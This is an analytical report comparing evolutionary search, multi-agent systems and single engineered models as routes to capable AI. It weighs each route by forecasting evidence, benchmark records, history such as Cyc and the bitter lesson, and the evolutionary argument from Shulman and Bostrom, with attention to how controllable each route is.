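# Evolutionary search, systems of many agents and single engineered minds as routes to capable AI

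## The question and its terms

People who expect machines to match human ability across most intellectual work have never agreed on how such machines will be built. Some expect to evolve them through a process in which a computer generates many candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats. Others expect to combine many simpler systems into a group that can do what no member can do alone. Still others expect engineers to build one general system. The disagreement matters for safety as well as forecasting, because machines produced by one route may be easier to understand and correct than those produced by another.

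The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson described part of this disagreement in *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), an essay for MIT Technology Review. Design, he wrote, offers "predictability, efficiency, and control", and produces parts that engineers understand well enough to reuse elsewhere. But he argued that designed systems break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. Evolution can produce greater complexity, since biology proves that a simple repeated procedure can create something more complex than what it started from. However, the people who run the procedure may not understand the result, as with a sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved. Jurvetson concluded that design and evolution are "divergent paths", and left open whether anyone could combine them and keep some control over a machine smarter than its makers.

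Jurvetson expected the opacity to last because of Stephen Wolfram's theory of computational equivalence, which suggests that some processes have no shortcut, so one has to run every step to learn the result. In the comments under a later post on his own site, steve.blog (2010), he gave the example of Rule 30, a simple rule that fills a grid row by row, and argued that nobody can get a distant row without computing the rows before it. This argument is about predicting what a process will produce. Someone repairing a system has a different task, which is to take the finished product apart. Jurvetson held that this task has no shortcut either, for a neural network or an evolved program, but Rule 30 doesn't show that.

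### Basic terms

Evolutionary search means producing variants of candidate solutions, scoring them, keeping the better ones and repeating. For example, a firm that wants a short delivery route can have a computer generate a hundred random routes, measure them, discard the longer half, make altered copies of the rest and measure again. The procedure works even if nobody knows why a route is short. The program or test that does the scoring is the evaluator (the term in biology and older computing papers is "fitness function").

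Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The training program computes how each weight affects the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Whereas an evolutionary search makes a change and then measures the score, gradient descent calculates beforehand which small change will help. This requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights.

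A base model is a large neural network, usually a language model, that a developer trains once and people then use for many tasks. By itself it turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools and reading the results. The difference is mostly in the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model (called a "harness" in benchmark reports). Given a bug report, a model without a scaffold can only return text, but with one it can open the files, run the tests, read the failure message and try again. Several agents, each with its own context (the text a model can read at a given moment), make a multi-agent system if they exchange messages or divide a task. The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits the task and combines the results.

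### Two distinctions and a grid

The usual choice between evolution, many agents and one engineered mind mixes how people produce a system with what it consists of. "Evolution" describes how they produce it, "many agents" describes what it consists of, and "one engineered mind" covers both. The options can therefore overlap, since people could either evolve or design a team of agents.

The MIT Technology Review essay conflates design with modularity, since it credits design with making parts understandable and reusable, which are benefits of modularity. Programmers can write code in which no part makes sense alone, and an evolutionary search can work within partitions that somebody fixed in advance. Readers suggested such partitioned searches under the longer version that Jurvetson posted, steve.blog's *the dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006). One suggested evolving an image matcher,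 a language parser and a trend analyser separately, each behind a defined interface, and connecting them by ordinary engineering. Another had proposed imposing interfaces on the search to make its results easier to understand. Jurvetson wondered in reply whether the search would then optimize each part at the expense of the whole, and whether a designer could know the right layout beforehand.

| | One system | Many systems |
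|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary search** | Hillis's evolved sorting program | The separately evolved matcher, parser and analyser that a steve.blog reader proposed |
| **Design** | Microsoft Word, which programmers wrote line by line | A team of agents whose roles and orchestrator engineers laid out |

The top right cell holds a proposal, which is mixed because people would still design the connections between the evolved parts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that a collective of AI systems may come from deliberate orchestration but may also emerge from a market in AI services, an idea it takes from Eric Drexler. The market route fits neither row, because nobody designs the whole or writes an evaluator for it.

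### Hard cases

The grid has no obvious cell for language models, the kind of system most people now mean by AI. Engineers choose a model's architecture, its training text and the error that training should reduce. Gradient descent, a search that isn't evolutionary, then finds the weights, which hold most of what the model can do. Jurvetson was describing the weights when he listed the training of neural networks among the methods that imitate evolution, and the longer steve.blog version treats a trained network as opaque in the same way as an evolved program. Those who speak of an engineered mind are describing the training procedure, which people do design. Each description is right about the part it covers, so a claim that somebody "designed" a language model is hard to assess until it's clear whether it refers to the procedure or the weights.

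Evolutionary search and gradient descent are closely related in some cases. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses one of the simplest evolutionary schemes, which has a single network and no population. At each step the program adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². It keeps the change if the error falls. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. Because the program rejects some of the changes that raise the error, and rejects more of them where the slope is steeper, the changes it keeps lower the error on average. In the limit of very small mutations, and averaged over many runs, the weights move exactly as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

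That result is narrower than its title might suggest, because Whitelam and colleagues exclude schemes with communicating populations, and those that change a network's wiring, from the correspondence with simple gradient descent. The two methods also agree best when mutations are small, but the learning rate shrinks with the square of the mutation size, so progress is then very slow. Still, the result rules out the idea that evolved and trained weights must be different in kind.

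Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model on one job. If each copy answers the same question alone and a program takes the most common answer, the company is using majority voting, which amounts to sampling one model a thousand times. If the copies split the job and pass results to one another, they form a multi-agent system. They are still monolithic in the sense that one model, trained as a whole, supplies most of the capability, and all thousand copies share any gap in its knowledge. Genewein and colleagues treat copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a coordinated collective. They also observe that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, consisting of different instructions given to a generalist, so the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open research question whether such copies can add anything beyond that.

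Counting gets harder still when the number changes during the job. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe agents that make copies of themselves, hand out subtasks and recombine the results. No agreed standard settles when such a group amounts to a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026)

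 makes the point that the field still lacks a coherent framework for defining one. For present purposes the working test is whether there are several contexts and whether anything passes between them.

A single network can also have specialised parts. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if it consists of subsystems whose elements connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. By that standard, modularity is nearly everywhere in AI. Deep networks have layers, and a "mixture of experts" has subnetworks and sends each piece of input to only a few of them. Some structure appears without anyone planning it, such as induction heads, which are small mechanisms in language models that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it.

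This sense of "modular" is too broad for questions of control. A stricter sense requires parts that people can understand, test and replace separately through defined interfaces. Salatiello lists replacing a module with a better one and porting a module into a new system among the benefits of modular engineering. A driver can do this with a car battery, but an engineer who moved an expert from one language model to another would ordinarily have to retrain, because training fitted each expert to its neighbours. So a mixture of experts counts as one system with internal structure.

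The same goes for what Evans and colleagues call a "society of thought". They report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce debates between different perspectives in those steps, and that these debates causally explain the models' advantage on hard problems. Their essay argues for a position and relies here on the group's own study. Even if the finding holds, the perspectives share one set of weights and one context, so the finding is about how one system reasons and doesn't show whether several systems would do better.

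Some systems also combine evolution with gradient descent. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model trained by gradient descent writes the variants for an evolutionary search over programs, and people set the evaluator. According to slides from a UT Austin course on neuroevolution, evolution arranged the building blocks of AmoebaNet, an image classifier, while gradient descent set its weights, since more than a million weights are difficult to evolve directly. AmoebaNet was state of the art in 2018 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Because people combine the two methods, Jurvetson's "divergent paths" need a narrow reading. The open part of his question is how much control remains when they do.

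In a 2010 steve.blog post, Jurvetson quotes an unnamed speaker who objected to evolutionary search on the grounds that anyone able to specify the selection pressure might as well design the system directly. Jurvetson disagreed, but he granted part of the objection for narrow tasks such as sorting, where an evolved program may be about as complex as the test that selected it. He was interested in searches in a setting as rich as the real world, where nobody could have written down the answer.

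### What "likelier" means

Someone who calls a route likelier may mean that it will reach a capability first, that it will need the fewest resources to get there, or that it will contribute most to whatever system does. These three meanings can favor different routes, even for the same system. Suppose a team of agents, all running on one base model, is the first system to manage a large building project from start to finish. The multi-agent route then got there first, but a larger single model might have done it with half the computing power. And if the base model could already do nearly every step alone, its training contributed most, so advocates of both routes could claim the result.

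Genewein and colleagues distinguish these meanings fairly well. They credit the scaling of models and data with most of the past decade's progress, which is a claim about contribution. They say it is unclear whether adding agents or enlarging individual models uses computing power more efficiently, which is a question about efficiency. They also stress that their pathways are not mutually exclusive and that gains on several may compound. If so, credit is hard to divide, because when two contributions multiply, removing either one can destroy most of the result.

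Evans and colleagues make a bolder claim. They call the picture of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong and expect more powerful AI to come from richer social systems. They are forecasting where future gains will come from, but they don't estimate the resources those gains would require. Jurvetson's point about biology fits none of the three meanings, because an existence proof shows that a route can work but not how likely it is to work.

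In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means one system, or a group acting as one, that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. The pathways in *From AGI to ASI* start from roughly that point and lead to superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues describe as outperforming large organised groups of human experts. Evidence that a route leads from AGI to superintelligence doesn't necessarily show that it can produce AGI in the first place.

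### Four tests of control

"Controllability" covers how far people can predict a system's behaviour, inspect its reasons, correct or stop it, and trace a fault to its source. A person who presses the button for the fourth floor can predict where the lift will go. A bank clerk who refuses a loan can show the reason by opening the file and pointing to the income figure that fell short. A good correction has the intended effect and little else, as when a cook who finds a soup too salty halves the salt in the recipe and the next soup is less salty but otherwise the same. If a carton of milk makes somebody ill, investigators can use the batch number to trace it to a particular dairy and day.

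A system can pass one test and fail another. Most drivers can predict what the brake pedal will do but couldn't explain the hydraulics. A dairy can trace a bad batch to one machine without knowing how to repair it. The difference between inspecting and correcting matters a good deal for AI, because a developer may be able to train a behaviour away without learning what produced it.

The MIT Technology Review essay touches on prediction, inspection and correction, but not tracing. Twenty years later, Jurvetson was more pessimistic. In an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *The difficulty with trying to understand how AI works* (2026), he grouped evolution and today's language models together as iterative methods whose products no one understands, and said that people will never have the safety, control or interpretability they imagine. In steve.blog's *AI and the Universal Innervation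 of the Economy* (2026), he wrote in summary that making AI is closer to parenting a teenager than to intelligent design.

Jurvetson's comparison with teenagers is less bleak than he intends when the tests are considered separately. Parents can't inspect a teenager's reasoning, but they can often predict what he will do and sometimes change it. A developer who can't repair a fault inside a finished model can still make a correction by changing the training and producing another model. Jurvetson recommends this in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview when he advises making a better one next time.

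## What a single engineered mind is, and the case for it

In advising people to make a better model next time, Jurvetson assumes that training produces the machine. For decades many researchers planned to write the machine by hand, so "a single engineered mind" has had two meanings. In the older one, people write down what the machine knows and the rules by which it reasons. In the newer one, people design a training procedure by which the machine learns from data.

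### Minds written by hand

The best-known project of the older kind is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* (Wolfram, 2023) describes his idea as encoding knowledge of the world as statements of logic and combining them to derive conclusions. If someone enters that every mouse is a rodent and every rodent is a mammal, the program can work out that every mouse is a mammal. General rules save a lot of typing. With 10,000 groups of animals and plants, a person would need about 50 million statements like "no mouse is a moose" to cover every pair. One rule can do the same job by stating that two groups share no members unless one is known to contain the other.

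Even with such rules, the labour was enormous. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, from which the program had inferred millions more. Manual entry was meant to end eventually, because Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, according to a history by Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Cyc never reached that point. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total at 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also describes the company behind Cyc as secretive, so outsiders had little chance to find such evidence if it existed.

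People could trace Cyc's conclusions to explicit statements and correct them, which they can't do with today's models. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The program was meant to return patients for a clinical study, along with the chain of logic that selected each one. If a patient was listed by mistake, someone could follow the chain to the faulty statement and change it. This is a very good design by the previous section's tests of control, but Cyc's capabilities were weak.

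Other projects focused more on the reasoning machinery. In Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, programmers supply if-then rules. When no rule settles the next step, Soar works it out as a smaller, separate problem and stores the solution as a new rule. Soar therefore learns, but within a framework that people wrote, and it has never handled nearly as wide a range of tasks as current language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early proposal for self-improving AI from 2003, goes further. It may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected score. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for useful programs, and the Gödel machine remains a theoretical design.

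Hand-coded reasoning is still used, but mainly as a component of larger systems. For example, Salatiello describes a system by Mao and colleagues (2019) that answers questions about pictures. Trained networks recognise the objects and translate the question into a short program, which an ordinary program executor then runs to get the answer.

### The bitter lesson

The case for a general model that learns its contents usually starts from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. The cost of computation falls exponentially, but the amount available hardly changes during one research project, so a researcher who wants better results soon will add knowledge of the subject. This works for a while, but it makes the program complicated, so the program can't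 make good use of the much greater computation that becomes available later.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers dropped handmade descriptions of edges and shapes in favour of deep networks. Sutton notes that these networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, so some built-in structure remains.

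DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's lesson but asks which problems it covers. The question is fair, because Sutton's cases all supply plenty to learn from. A program can play a game millions of times and get an exact score, and speech and images come in very large collections. A machine learning to negotiate peace treaties would have neither exact scores nor many examples. Salatiello raises a related worry that developers have nearly used up the public text on the internet, and that models trained on text from other models can degrade.

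Developers have partly got around the shortage of text. The research institute Epoch AI finds in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of general capability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This method depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the faster progress, but it fits Sutton's view that learning can keep making use of more computation.

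The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't favour a single system. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but evolutionary search is a kind of search, and a thousand specialised networks can all learn. His history is therefore strong evidence against Cyc but little evidence against the other routes. Advocates of a single mind need further premises to show why the learning should happen in one system.

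### Shared skills and interference

One such premise is that skills learned together help one another. Suppose a hospital has only a few hundred labelled scans of a rare disease. A network trained on those alone would probably do badly, but one that has seen millions of ordinary photographs can already recognise edges and textures, so the hospital only has to teach it to identify the disease. Salatiello reviews many successful uses of this technique, as well as cases where developers adapted a language model to new tasks in new languages by combining a small addition for the task with another for the language.

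Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives a more striking example. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. It did well even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. This is the developer's own claim. The previous version scored 27.6%, and anything Anthropic changed between the two could account for the difference. Google DeepMind used a dedicated robotics model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on real production lines at Mercedes-Benz, where it sorted parts with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

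The objection is that tasks also interfere. During training, every task that uses a weight affects how it changes. If task A would improve with a change of +0.3 and task B with a change of −0.2, gradient descent on both together moves the weight by +0.1. That is a third of the change task A needed, and it makes task B slightly worse. If the developer trains on A first and B afterwards, the second round can overwrite what the model learned in the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A theorem that no single learner can be best at every possible task is also part of the argument for specialised systems.

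Engineers can prevent the overwriting by giving each task its own weights and training those on that task alone. Training on B then leaves A unchanged, so it can't improve A either. Some designs compromise by freezing a shared network and adding a new module for each new task. Salatiello also cites experiments by Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) in which one module for a group of related subtasks could do better than a separate module for each, probably because it learned what they had in common. This supports sharing among related tasks, but it's much weaker support for training one network on tasks as different as contract law and controlling robot arms. The case for that rests on results like Anthropic's.

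### The cost of improving one model

Advocates also argue that one model is cheaper to improve than many. A company that uses a single model for translation, tax questions and programming pays for one training run, and every department benefits. With thirty specialised models, it would have to pay for thirty runs or leave some models out of date. Specialising a general model can also be cheap. Salatiello notes that training the whole network for a new task is often unnecessary, because it can be enough to train small "adapter" modules placed between its layers.

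However, a model that's cheap to improve may be expensive to run. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for Fable 5.2. Meta charges $0.10 for Muse Ember, which PYMNTS describes as handling repetitive tasks while a bigger model plans. That 80-fold difference would matter to a company that sorts a million invoices a day. OpenAI likewise sells a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, alongside its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI also says that a version of Astra configured for lawyers did better on legal work than the standard one.

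These prices show that the companies with the strongest general models don't expect customers to use one model for everything. They don't refute the premise, because it is about improvement, and Astra for Law, for example, benefits from whatever OpenAI spent on Astra. But the premise leaves out a drawback of sharing one model. Retraining it for better tax answers can make its translations worse, and the company then has to retest every department's work. Current prices aren't enough for a fair comparison, which would need the total cost of training, running and retesting both one shared model and a set of specialists that did the same jobs.

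### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doesn't think language models, the most popular version of the single general model, are a viable path to human-level intelligence. The design he proposed in 2022 shows what he thinks they lack.

As Salatiello describes it, the design has six parts: perception, a world model, short-term memory, an actor, a cost module and a configurator. In familiar situations, the actor chooses an action directly from what it perceives. In new ones, the system plans. For example, if a robot has to get a full cup out of a crowded cupboard, the actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it, giving a spill a high cost. The actor revises the movements until the predicted cost is as low as possible. The system then trains the actor on the successful plan so that it can skip the planning next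 time.

All six parts are differentiable, so gradient descent can train them together. LeCun is therefore also proposing a single engineered mind in the newer sense, but he would build in more structure than the developers of language models do. His division into quick reactions and slow planning mirrors a well-known theory of human psychology, and Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think". LeCun can reasonably reply that people would choose only the layout and the world model would learn its contents. Whether LeCun or Sutton is right depends on how such a system performs when trained at the scale of the largest language models, which nobody has yet shown.

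### Mixture-of-experts

LeCun's parts have jobs that a designer assigned. Many of the largest language models have parts of another kind, called experts, whose jobs nobody assigned. In an ordinary network every token passes through all the weights, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each one. The selection works as follows, taking a layer with eight experts:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*.
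2. The router, a small network that learns along with the rest of the model, computes a score for each expert. Say experts 3 and 7 score highest.
3. The layer runs *x* through experts 3 and 7 and skips the other six.
4. It adds the two results in proportion to their scores. If the scores work out at 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7·*m*₃(*x*) + 0.3·*m*₇(*x*), where *m*₃ and *m*₇ stand for what each expert computes.
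5. The output goes to the next layer. If that layer also has experts, its own router makes a fresh selection.

In this example a quarter of the layer's expert weights are active for each token, but the share can be much lower. Epoch AI lists an Alibaba model labelled 397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them per token, or roughly 4%. This design lets a developer add knowledge without adding much computation per token. According to Salatiello, an early version by Shazeer and colleagues (2017) increased capacity a thousandfold with a modest rise in computation. The later Switch Transformer sends each token to a single expert, and its developers trained it seven times faster.

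A mixture of experts isn't modular in the strict sense, although its name suggests a panel of specialists. In a strictly modular system, each part has a distinct job, and an engineer could test the chemistry expert, find it out of date and replace it with a better one. The jobs in a mixture of experts emerge from training, and Salatiello reports that when nobody tells a modular network how a task divides up, its modules often don't specialise. Testing one expert alone is difficult because its input and output are lists of numbers from the middle of a calculation, with no independent standard for a correct answer. Replacing an expert, or moving one to another model, would ordinarily require retraining.

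Other arrangements come closer. Many company chatbots look up documents in a database before they answer. If the refund policy changes, an employee can replace one document and check that the new one is correct, without changing the model. Some researchers also combine models that different teams trained separately, so each one at least worked by itself beforehand.

### Whether trained networks form separable parts

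A network without any experts could still develop usable parts because they improve its performance during training. Some evidence suggests that this happens. In image networks, early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. Language models contain "knowledge neurons", which become active when the model recalls a particular fact. Training on several tasks at once also seems to encourage a network to separate into parts. But the boundaries between parts are blurry, and in very deep networks neighbouring layers do similar work.

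Csordás and colleagues (2020), whose work Salatiello reviews, ran a more demanding test. To find the weights responsible for one subtask, they kept a trained network's weights fixed and trained a mask that switches each weight on or off, so that the weights left on could still do the subtask. They found subnetworks for particular functions, but the network didn't use the same subnetwork when the same function came up in a different combination.

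That result matters for both capability and control. Suppose a network adds numbers in one place when it handles invoices and in another when it handles recipes. What it learns about addition from invoices won't necessarily help with recipes, which weakens the premise about shared skills. An engineer who fixes a fault in one place will also leave it in the other. But the experiments are from 2020 and used much smaller networks than today's. Later studies of language models have found components that the model reuses across similar tasks, especially in larger models, though nobody has shown that these components are separate enough to swap.

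### The record of general models

Whatever their internal structure, general models have improved quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score depends on how far its capability *C* exceeds the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

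Here *a* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, which makes it possible to compare two models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
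|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an overall score of 166. Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, and Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. The chart puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the table, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive. The rise since GPT-4 is therefore 52 points on that chart, and subtracting the table's 126 from 174 would understate it.

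Developers can train for the index's benchmarks, some results depend on the scaffold, and a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A more basic problem is that the index favours breadth. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. In its table, for example, the general model Yi-34B scores 117, while DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model of about the same size released on the same day in November 2023, scores 96. That is sensible for an index of general capability, but it doesn't show that a set of specialists would do worse than one generalist, because the index does not score sets of models.

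The other reason for caution is unequal funding. Epoch AI (2025) notes that the index can compare the leading models with ones trained on 100,000 times less computation. Developers have scaled general models across that whole range, and no other route has had comparable investment. Cyc, for example, spent $200 million over 40 years, or $5 million a year. The progress of general models is therefore very weak evidence of how well other routes could have done with similar funding.

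The spending on general models is itself some evidence that this route works, since investors had seen early language models improve predictably with size. But early results can mislead. In Sutton's own history, search looked like a poor way to play Go for 20 years after it had won at chess, and anyone judging it by those results would have dropped it. It succeeded once there was enough computation and a way to learn from self-play. The single general model reached today's capabilities first, but showing that it also needed the fewest resources would require giving the rival routes similar budgets and comparing the results.

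## The argument from biological evolution

Evolutionary search has had far less money than general models, but its advocates can point to a success that no other route has, because natural selection has already produced human minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that this should give engineers confidence, much as birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly before anyone had built an aeroplane. The argument has four premises:

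1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did so by variation and selection, without foresight.
3. Computers can run a comparable search.
4. People can direct that search better than nature did.

Advocates conclude from these premises that human-level AI is possible and that evolving it is the most likely way to get it. The first conclusion requires little more than premise 1 and the assumption that evolution worked mechanically, without miracles. The second requires all four premises and a comparison with the other routes. Moravec's own example shows the difference, since birds proved that flight was possible but engineers designed aeroplanes rather than breeding them.

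Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. The "argument from problem difficulty" is that a blind process found intelligence, so it can't be extremely hard to find, and engineers will probably find it by some method. This version relies on optimism about engineers that biology can't justify, and anyone with enough of that optimism wouldn't need the biology. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Neither version shows that evolution is the easiest method. Both also need the premise, missing from the list above, that evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

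### Luck and the selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom show why evolution could have been very lucky to produce intelligence, even though it succeeded on the only planet anyone has examined closely. Suppose that brains improve along a smooth path, and most planets with life eventually produce something like humans. Or suppose that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, everyone who wonders how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

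If evolution needed that much luck, an engineer who replayed it on a computer would have to simulate a vast number of planets to count on one success.

Whether our existence is evidence against such luck depends on how people should reason about their position as observers. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this learns that she is in room 7 and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

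Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, here all the people God created. Her chance of being in the first ten rooms is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0.01 if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she learns her room number, tails is 100 times likelier than heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

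The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or took extreme luck, so our existence is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under SIA, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Even if biologists had evidence that favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be favoured by a factor of 10^976.

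This result is suspiciously strong, given that it uses no evidence from animals. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this implication, but for everyone else the argument depends on the biological record.

### Other animals and the timing of evolution

The selection effect guarantees that people will find every necessary step among their own ancestors, but not in other branches of life. So when another branch evolves an ability independently, that is evidence that the ability isn't too hard to evolve.

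Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. The lines that led to humans and crows split about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to produce an animal as intelligent as a crow from that wormlike ancestor.

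Slides by Shulman list three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard. Or these animals may all have inherited a brain design from their common ancestor that happened to be unusually easy to extend. The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, proteins that were already present in the common ancestor. The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because humans have driven the other hominids to extinction and occupy the niche that a rival would need.

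Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it would be surprising for humans to have appeared so late. It would also be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts, and that Earth was lucky.

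However, the same dates limit how many lucky steps there can have been. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a row within time *t* grows roughly as *t*^*n*. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, so among planets where all *n* steps are completed, the share where this happens as early as it did on Earth is about 0.8^*n*. With seven hard steps the share is 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With 20 it would be about 1%, and with 100 about one in five billion. Human evolution may therefore have involved a few extraordinarily lucky steps, but it can't have depended on luck at every stage. The model also makes it very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those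 of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument still holds despite the selection effect, with strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. The evidence is best for the period after nervous systems appeared, which also matters most to AI developers if the difficulty lies in designing brains. The argument bears on whether human-level AI is feasible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between evolving it and building it some other way.

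### The cost of repeating evolution

Premise 3 is about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the requirement by counting neurons. The world has about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the total would be 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To run 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would need:

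10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 (the speed-up) = 10^37 operations per second

Their estimates of the computing power required range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The lower figure looks too small, since even the least demanding model they mention would need about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a similar idea to forecast when AI would transform the economy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares six ways of estimating the computation needed to train such a system. One, the "evolution anchor", assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. She multiplied roughly 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second, which gives the 10^41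 operations that *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists as her original estimate. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) describes the figure as an upper bound and notes that it received only 10% of the weight in her final average.

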